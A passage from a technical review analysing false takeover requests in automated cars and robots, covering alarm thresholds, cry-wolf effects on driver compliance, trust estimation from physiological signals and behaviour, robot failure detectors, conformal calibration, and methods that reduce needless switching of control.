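This is true when *p* is above about 21%. By the same calculation, a driver should only follow a suggestion not to avoid if it is right more than 79% of the time.

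In the experiment without time pressure, the car announced an accuracy of 60%, 90% or 99%. Drivers followed its suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but the share they followed stayed below that accuracy. This gap can arise without excessive distrust. At 60% accuracy, the ratings imply that drivers should always avoid the possible collision, whatever the car suggests. Since the car made each suggestion equally often, drivers who did this would follow only half of its suggestions.

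The ratings probably understate how much worse a collision is than a needless manoeuvre. They imply that failing to avoid a real collision is only about 3.8 times as bad as manoeuvring needlessly, but a scale that ends at 10 can hardly show a difference of several hundred times.

The experiments can't be used to estimate *w*, because drivers never learned whether a suggestion had been right and so couldn't react to a history of false requests. The stated accuracy also combined false alarms with misses, and drivers responded by pressing keys. But the results show that a response function should include the time available. Drivers' decisions scored 15% below the best possible value with unlimited time, 24% below with 2.5 seconds and 49% below with half a second.

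Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such a model could help decide when to alert drivers. In a trial with eight people, the car either beeped before every suggestion, never beeped, or beeped only in situations where decisions had been poor in the earlier experiments. Drivers achieved 79% of the best possible score with selective beeps, 41% with constant beeps and 29% with none. One driver said they became indifferent to constant beeping. The trial was too small to establish the size of the benefit, but it suggests that alerts work better when designers choose the occasions carefully.

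### Late responses, recovery and disuse

The worked example treats each request as either answered or ignored, but false alarms often make people respond more slowly instead. Suppose people eventually answer every request, but at the sensitive setting they sometimes answer too late to prevent any of the loss. If this happens in more than about 12% of real needs, and never at the strict setting, the sensitive setting loses its advantage. A delay of 0.13 seconds, as in the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, might have almost no effect when a driver has eight seconds to act, but could matter when the driver has only two.

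Compliance can also recover after a true request. Sawada and colleagues modelled this for flood warnings by letting trust change after each event:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \begin{cases} +\tau_{TP} & \text{after a true warning} \\ -\tau_{FP} & \text{after a false warning} \\ -\tau_{FN} & \text{after a miss} \end{cases}$$

Trust stays between 0 and 1, and each τ sets the size of one kind of change. The community's readiness to act depends on its trust and its memory of past floods. In 1,000-year simulations, a very low threshold increased flood losses even when responding to warnings cost nothing, because false alarms made people less prepared for later floods. Sawada and colleagues call this an "implicit cost". In one simulation, a decade of repeated false alarms reduced trust so much that a severe flood 12 years later did extra damage despite an accurate warning.

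Leaving misses aside, average trust rises under this rule only if the predictive value exceeds

$$\frac{\tau_{FP}}{\tau_{TP}+\tau_{FP}}$$

If a true warning restores as much trust as a false one removes, more than half the warnings must be true for trust to grow. At the sensitive setting in the worked example, where one request in ten is true, each true request would have to restore as much trust as nine false ones remove. Drivers in Weibull's study recovered much of their compliance after a single true alert, which suggests true requests can have a large effect. But the flood model was not based on such data, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that evidence does not fully support their trust equation.

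The choice of threshold mattered more in simulations where floods were rare, because the warning system had fewer chances to regain trust. An automated car that seldom needs its driver may have the same problem.

Some people may switch the system off, as with Paté-Cornell's smoke alarm. If a person who does this loses all protection, their cost in the worked example is 1,000. If everyone else complies fully, the sensitive setting becomes worse than the strict one when it leads about 13% more people to switch the system off. In a car, however, a driver who switches off the automation goes back to driving, so the cost is the lost convenience and any difference in safety between the driver and the automation.

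### Caps on false requests and better detectors

Designers can avoid estimating a full compliance function by setting a limit on false alarms and catching as many hazards as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses this approach, known as the Neyman–Pearson method, for a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards detected by sound. Designers must still know how many false alarms people will tolerate, and the method treats every rate below the limit as equally acceptable.

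The results also show that a limit drivers would tolerate can be hard to meet. When the system was allowed false alarms in up to 1% of short time windows, it produced 58 per hour of hazard-free driving, and at 5% it produced 262. Lerner and colleagues doubted that drivers would accept even one an hour. The recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free driving, so a single false alarm counted as nearly ten an hour, and the experiment could not have confirmed a rate as low as one an hour.

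A better detector is the only way to reduce both false alarms and misses. The two settings in the worked example could belong to one detector with a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3.2, if the sensitive setting's ten true requests are rounded up from 9.7. If engineers raised *d′* to about 4.7, the system could catch practically all ten needs with eight false requests, and the cost with full compliance would fall to 18. Even at a *w* of 0.8, the cost would be about 367, compared with 530 for the old detector's strict setting and 748 for its sensitive one.

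A designer with a better system still has to choose a threshold. In the flood simulations, people's reactions to errors affected the best threshold more when forecasts were accurate than when they were poor. Poor forecasts left less room to adjust the threshold to those reactions, because only a narrow range of thresholds gave a reasonable balance of hits, misses and false alarms.

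## Handing back control on estimated trust or confidence

The threshold models take the probability that the person is needed as given, but a switching scheme has to estimate it from measurable data. Some schemes estimate how much the person trusts the machine and hand back control when that estimate is low, while others estimate the machine's chance of failing. Errors in either estimate can produce needless handbacks.

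A correct estimate of distrust can also lead to a needless handback, because the driver may be wrong to distrust the car. The usual reason for basing control on trust is that people accept more autonomy from machines they trust. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) calls matching a robot's autonomy to the person's estimated trust the intuitive strategy, but criticises it as merely reactive and wasteful of the robot's abilities. Not every scheme gives trusted robots more autonomy. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), which tested automatic switching in simulation, the person steers a robot by hand when he or she trusts it.

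### Estimating trust from the body

Ayoub and colleagues ran their simulator experiment mainly to try to predict the students' trust ratings from bodily signals. They counted a rating of 5 or more out of 10 as trust and anything lower as distrust. They calculated 17 measures of heart rate, skin conductance and gaze for the 25 seconds before each rating. They then trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to classify each 25-second period as trust or distrust. It worked best with seven of the measures.

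A car with such a program could classify its driver's trust every 25 seconds without asking for a rating, and hand back control when it detected distrust. Ayoub and colleagues suggest using the predictions to correct excessive or insufficient trust, but they did not connect the predictions to the car's controls.

For recognising trust, the paper reports a precision of 83.4% (the share of windows classified as trusting that really were) and a recall of 95.5% (the share of trusting windows that the program recognised), which combine into an F1 score of 89.1%. A scheme that acts on distrust depends on how well the program recognises distrust. The paper gives no error rates for this, but they can be calculated from the precision, the recall and the number of windows of each kind.

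| | Classified as trusting | Classified as distrusting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,745 trusting windows | 1,667 | 78 |
| 484 distrusting windows | 332 | 152 |

The program therefore detected only about 31% of distrust, and about a third of its distrust flags were wrong. Its F1 score for distrust would be about 43%. The score for trust looks high because most windows showed trust. A program that classified every window as trust would score 87.8% and detect no distrust.

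The researchers also trained the program on equal numbers of trusting and distrusting windows. By the same calculation, that version detected about 70% of distrusting windows but wrongly flagged about 20% of trusting windows as distrusting. The next table applies both versions to a driver who distrusts the car 5% of the time, with 144 readings an hour.

| Training data | True distrust flags per hour | False distrust flags per hour | Share of flags that are true |
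|---|---|---|---|
| All windows | 2.3 | 6.2 | 27% |
| Equal numbers | 5 | 27 | 15% |

If every flag led to a handback, the more sensitive version would interrupt a trusting driver about once every two minutes.

The program could perform worse in a real car. Ayoub and colleagues left the false-request group out of training, so they did not test how the program classifies people who have just received a false request. They also don't say whether they kept each student's windows together when they split the data for testing. If they didn't, the program may have performed better in the test because it had been trained on other windows from the same students.

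The signals may not be specific to trust either. A higher maximum heart rate and higher skin conductance predicted more trust, but Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the students with higher skin conductance may have been enjoying Tetris more. If so, a driver who stopped playing might show lower skin conductance and be mistaken for someone who distrusts the car. More glances at the road predicted less trust, but drivers also look up because of heavy traffic or an approaching exit.

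### Estimating trust from behaviour

Behaviour is easier to record than skin conductance. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated trust from whether people let a robot work or interrupted it. Students supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. When it asked for help, they moved its arm with a joystick. They could also take over before it tried to collect an object.

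Without help, the robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, where something blocked the direct path. In the first experiment it asked for help at random, with 10% of easy objects and 33% of hard ones. The requests on easy objects come closest to being unnecessary. The researchers used data from 33 students to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each object.

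| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Failure with an easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Request on an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Success with a hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure with a hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Request on a hard object | 100% | 13% |

Needless requests left trust unchanged in this model, while failures often lowered it. The estimates for low trust are uncertain because students were rarely in that state. For example, the estimated chance that a request on a hard object restores trust is 13%, with a stated uncertainty of 17 percentage points.

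The researchers then calculated when the robot should ask. It never asked about easy objects, and asked about hard ones unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. That figure follows almost entirely from the scoring. A success earned 3 points, a failure cost 4, a request earned 1 and an interrupted attempt earned nothing. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Students let the robot proceed 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low, so an attempt was worth about 1.175 or 0.538 points. If *b* is the probability that trust is high, attempting is better than asking when

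$$1.175b + 0.538(1-b) > 1$$

This is true when *b* is above about 0.73. The robot asks the person to take over when trust is low because they would probably interrupt it anyway, although its chance of success is the same as when trust is high. It would have succeeded with three-quarters of the hard objects it handed over.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that used estimated trust and 69 with the other. Trust was also higher afterwards (50.7 compared with 44.9, *p* = 0.034). Based on the first experiment, though, always attempting hard objects would earn an average of 1.02 points, and always asking would earn 1 point. A robot that always asked about hard objects would therefore have been an equally reasonable comparison, and without it we can't tell how much of the gain came from estimating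 trust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave people a second task, following a moving ball with a mouse, which is closer to conditional automation because a request interrupts other work. The robot estimated trust from interruptions and tracking performance, and asked for help with hard objects when trust or attention to the tracking task was low. Only five people tested it. Their median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help, and they interrupted it 16 times instead of 23.

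### Whether handbacks and distrust reinforce each other

A needless handback might make a driver trust the car less. In a scheme that hands back control when estimated trust is low, this could lower the estimate and trigger another handback. Experiments on whether handbacks lower trust have had mixed results. Trust fell temporarily after some requests in the simulator and test-track experiments, but false requests made little difference to trust in Ayoub's experiment.

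The 11 people in Mangalindan and Srivastava's first experiment rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every object. Trust averaged 7.30 after a request for help on an easy object and 7.38 after a success with one. The researchers also fitted an equation in which trust after each object is 0.92 times the previous level plus an amount that depends on the event. That amount is +0.26 for a request on an easy object, and Mangalindan and Srivastava interpret positive values as a sign that asking for help can increase trust. But the 0.92 multiplier lowers trust each time, so if trust starts at 7, a request on an easy object reduces it to 6.70, while a success raises it to 7.20. Under this equation, needless requests slightly lower trust when it is already fairly high. Each person received only about three such requests, which is too few to settle whether they lower trust.

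How strong the loop is also depends on the classifier. Suppose that each handback has a probability *d* of making the driver distrust the car for the next *m* readings. With Ayoub's more sensitive version, each of those readings is about 50 percentage points more likely to produce a distrust flag, so one handback causes about *g* = 0.5*dm* extra ones. As long as *g* is below 1, each original handback leads to a total of

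$$\frac{1}{1-g}$$

If one handback in ten causes distrust for four readings, *g* is 0.2 and the total is 1.25. If half of them do, *g* reaches 1 and the handbacks no longer die out. These values of *d* and *m* are invented, because nobody has measured them with a working scheme.

The loop could form without any change in trust. In DEKRA's track experiment, people looked at the road and controls more after a false request. A classifier that treats glances at the road as a sign of distrust might then flag a driver who is only being careful. This is conjecture, since no experiment has let such a classifier control the handbacks.

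A robot that hands over every hard object while trust is low may also take longer to regain trust, because it has fewer chances to do so. In the model by Mangalindan and colleagues, an attempt at a hard object restores low trust about 29% of the time, even allowing for interruptions, compared with 13% for a request. These estimates are too uncertain to be confident that the rates differ.

### Estimating the machine's chance of failure

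A system that hands back control when the machine is likely to fail does not need an estimate of what the person feels. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector that combines two warning signs and is designed for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations.

One sign that the robot may need to hand back control is an unfamiliar scene. To detect this, the researchers train one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has random, fixed settings, on scenes from successful runs. The two networks' outputs match on familiar scenes and tend to differ on new ones. The other sign is uncertainty about what to do. The program generates many possible next movements and measures how widely they scatter. Two tight clusters, such as going left or right around an obstacle, are acceptable, but a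 broad scatter suggests that the robot has no clear plan.

Either sign alone can cause needless alarms, because robots can handle some unfamiliar scenes and are sometimes briefly uncertain during successful runs. FIPER adds up each score over recent readings and normally raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The table gives averages across the tasks, with detection time as a share of the maximum run time.

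| Signs required | How the threshold was set | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | For the whole run, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | For the whole run, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | For the whole run, varying over time | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | For the whole run, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
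| Either | Separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the third setting, which detected nine in ten failures but interrupted about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs it classified correctly, was 78%. The best of four earlier methods reached 69% and raised alarms somewhat later. Results ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair.

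Early alarms are useful only if they are selective. The last setting in the table detected failures almost immediately because it raised an alarm in nearly every run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a short detection time this way without being useful.

Failed runs also tend to last longer than successful ones, so a detector can appear to recognise failure when it mostly responds to elapsed time. Römer and colleagues found this with scores that accumulate over a whole run, which detected failures very late. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early warning in robot failure detection, compares alarms over a common observation window to avoid this problem. A car that requested a takeover mainly because a manoeuvre was taking a long time might often be right, but its driver would have little time to respond.

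### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses runs that played no part in training to set a threshold that limits the rate of false alarms. Engineers record the highest failure score in each successful run. Suppose there are 99 such runs and the engineers set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. If a new successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm.

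The method needs no examples of failure and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need enough runs. Römer and colleagues had only ten for each of their two real-robot tasks. With that few, even a threshold set at the highest recorded value guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most one in eleven, or about 9%.

The new run must also resemble the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses a threshold that changes during the run, notes that its guarantee depends on this condition and that examples of unseen tasks aren't available for calibration. In the experiments by Römer and colleagues, the bounds ranged from 1% to 10%, with an average of 5.5%. The two settings that used a threshold for the whole run and required both signs gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs, probably because the tests included altered objects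 and positions, which the guarantee does not cover. The same problem would arise for a car on a kind of road its engineers had not recorded.

Limiting the false-alarm rate at each moment is a much weaker guarantee than limiting it over a whole run. If 1% of readings produce a false alarm and a run has 100 independent readings, about 63% of successful runs will include at least one. Real readings are not independent, so the percentage would usually be lower. Still, when Römer and colleagues set the threshold separately for each moment, the false-alarm rate rose to 35% of successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the stronger guarantee, which limits the chance that a successful run includes any false alarm.

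Even that guarantee doesn't limit the share of requests that are false, which also depends on how often the machine fails. The next table gives the share of alarms that would be warranted at three failure rates. The first two columns of results use error rates from the experiments by Römer and colleagues, and the last assumes that a detector stays within a 5% bound and catches 72% of failures.

| Runs that would fail | 91% detected, 35% false alarms | 72% detected, 16% false alarms | 72% detected, 5% false alarms |
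|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 72% | 82% | 94% |
| 10 in 100 | 22% | 33% | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 4% | 13% |

A finished car should fail less often than robots in research laboratories do. If a car met a 5% bound on false requests for every ten minutes of driving, it would issue about three in ten hours. If it needed its driver once in those ten hours, at most a quarter of its requests would be necessary. To directly limit the share of requests that are false, engineers would have to know how often the car fails on the roads where people use it.

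### Fewer switches, and the delay this adds

Designers can reduce needless switching without a better estimate, but most methods add a delay somewhere.

| Method | Effect | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for switching out and back | Stops repeated switching around a single threshold | None before a handback, but the person keeps control for longer |
| Minimum holding time for the person | Stops the machine from taking control back at once | None before a handback |
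| Minimum holding time for the machine | Stops requests in quick succession | Up to the whole holding time |
| Confirmation over *n* readings | Removes isolated errors | *n* − 1 intervals between readings |
| Budget for requests | Limits how often the machine interrupts | None until the budget runs out, then until it renews |

Using separate thresholds for handing over control and taking it back, which engineers call hysteresis, helps when an estimate hovers around the switching point. Suppose a robot hands over at a 30% risk of failure. If it also takes control back at 30%, an estimate that moves between 28% and 32% makes control change hands each time it crosses the threshold. If the robot takes control back only below 10%, it hands over only once.

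*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied this to robots that learn from a supervisor's corrections. In simulations of three tasks, its method reduced switches between robot and supervisor control by an average of 60% compared with an earlier method, SafeDAgger, without worsening the robot's performance. A robot handling fabric also needed 60% fewer switches. The count does not separate needless switches from useful ones, so the share of false requests may not have fallen.

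Switching costs also lead to separate thresholds. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a machine and a person who each have a cost for switching control. Let *h* be the person's cost, *a* the machine's, and *p* the probability that a person's attempt to take control succeeds without the machine's agreement. In simplified form, the attempt is worthwhile if the person would reduce future costs by at least *h*/*p*. If *h* is 2, *a* is 1 and *p* is 0.8, the machine keeps control until the person would reduce future costs by 2.5. The person then keeps control until the machine would reduce them by 3, because switching back incurs both costs.

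Banik and Hovakimyan say that trust and workload influence *p* but don't model how, so a history of false requests has no effect on *p* unless someone adds it to the model. They propose estimating *p* from the person's interventions, but they tested the scheme only on a simulated drone and leave calibration with real operators to future work.

People seem to use something like separate thresholds for leaving autonomous control and returning to it. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which operators were slower to return to autonomous control after it had recovered than they had been to leave it. A needless handback could therefore reduce automated driving time by more than the length of the handback itself.

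Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first works well against isolated errors. With Ayoub's more sensitive classifier, requiring two distrust readings in a row would cut false flags from about 27 an hour to about five or six, if successive errors were independent. True flags would fall from about five to three or four. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because an unusual heart rate that causes one false reading is likely to cause another. The 25-second delay would matter little for distrust but would be far too long for a car about to leave its lane. Failure detectors take readings much more often. Römer and colleagues found that detectors based on a single reading flagged most successful runs. Adding up recent scores removed many of these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

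*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a successor to LazyDAgger, gives the robot a budget for requests and uses the novelty of a situation and the risk of failure to decide when to ask. A budget limits the number of interruptions, but not the share that are unnecessary. If a car asks once an hour, the most its budget allows, but needs help only once in ten hours, at least nine in ten of its requests will be unnecessary. A strict budget can also run out just before help is needed, so a safety-critical system would have to let urgent requests exceed it.

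### When people take control back

The clearest evidence of how people react to unwanted switches comes from remotely driven robots. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let both the operator and a program switch between joystick control and autonomous driving. The program compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose, and switched when the average shortfall crossed a threshold. The average changed slowly, so even the largest possible shortfall took 20 readings to trigger a switch. The program still switched far too often in a pilot test.

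The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with graded rules and set the program not to switch while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably freeing it from a tight spot. The new version worked well in simulation with 16 people. In a real building, with 12 people searching for toy victims and hazard signs, it caused conflict. For example, when some operators drove closer to read a sign, the program classified this as a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators took control back.

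The operator and the program made about 15 switches per search when both could switch, compared with nine when only the operator could. The program started only about 3.4 of the 15. It could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each change, but this did not prevent the conflict, which Chiou and colleagues think lasted longer than that. Searches in which the program switched more often also took longer (*r* = 0.68). The switches may have slowed people down, or the program may have intervened more when people were already struggling.

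These operators rejected switches that took control away from them, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about ignored takeover requests. Chiou and colleagues didn't test whether unwanted switches made people reject later switches that would have helped. None of the experiments with people in this section measured whether they complied with a needed handback after a series of false ones. In both studies of the shelf robot, people always took over when it asked, and the researchers did not analyse how quickly they did so. In the tests of failure detectors, no one had to answer the alarms.

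Measuring how false requests affect compliance would be harder with a trust-based scheme than with ordinary takeover requests, because the scheme issues requests when estimated trust is low. Low trust could slow drivers' responses whether or not earlier requests had been false. Drivers who distrust a car may also be watching the road already, which would make them respond faster and could hide a cry-wolf effect. An experiment could separate these influences by issuing some requests at random times, regardless of the trust estimate, and comparing the responses of drivers who had received different numbers of false requests.
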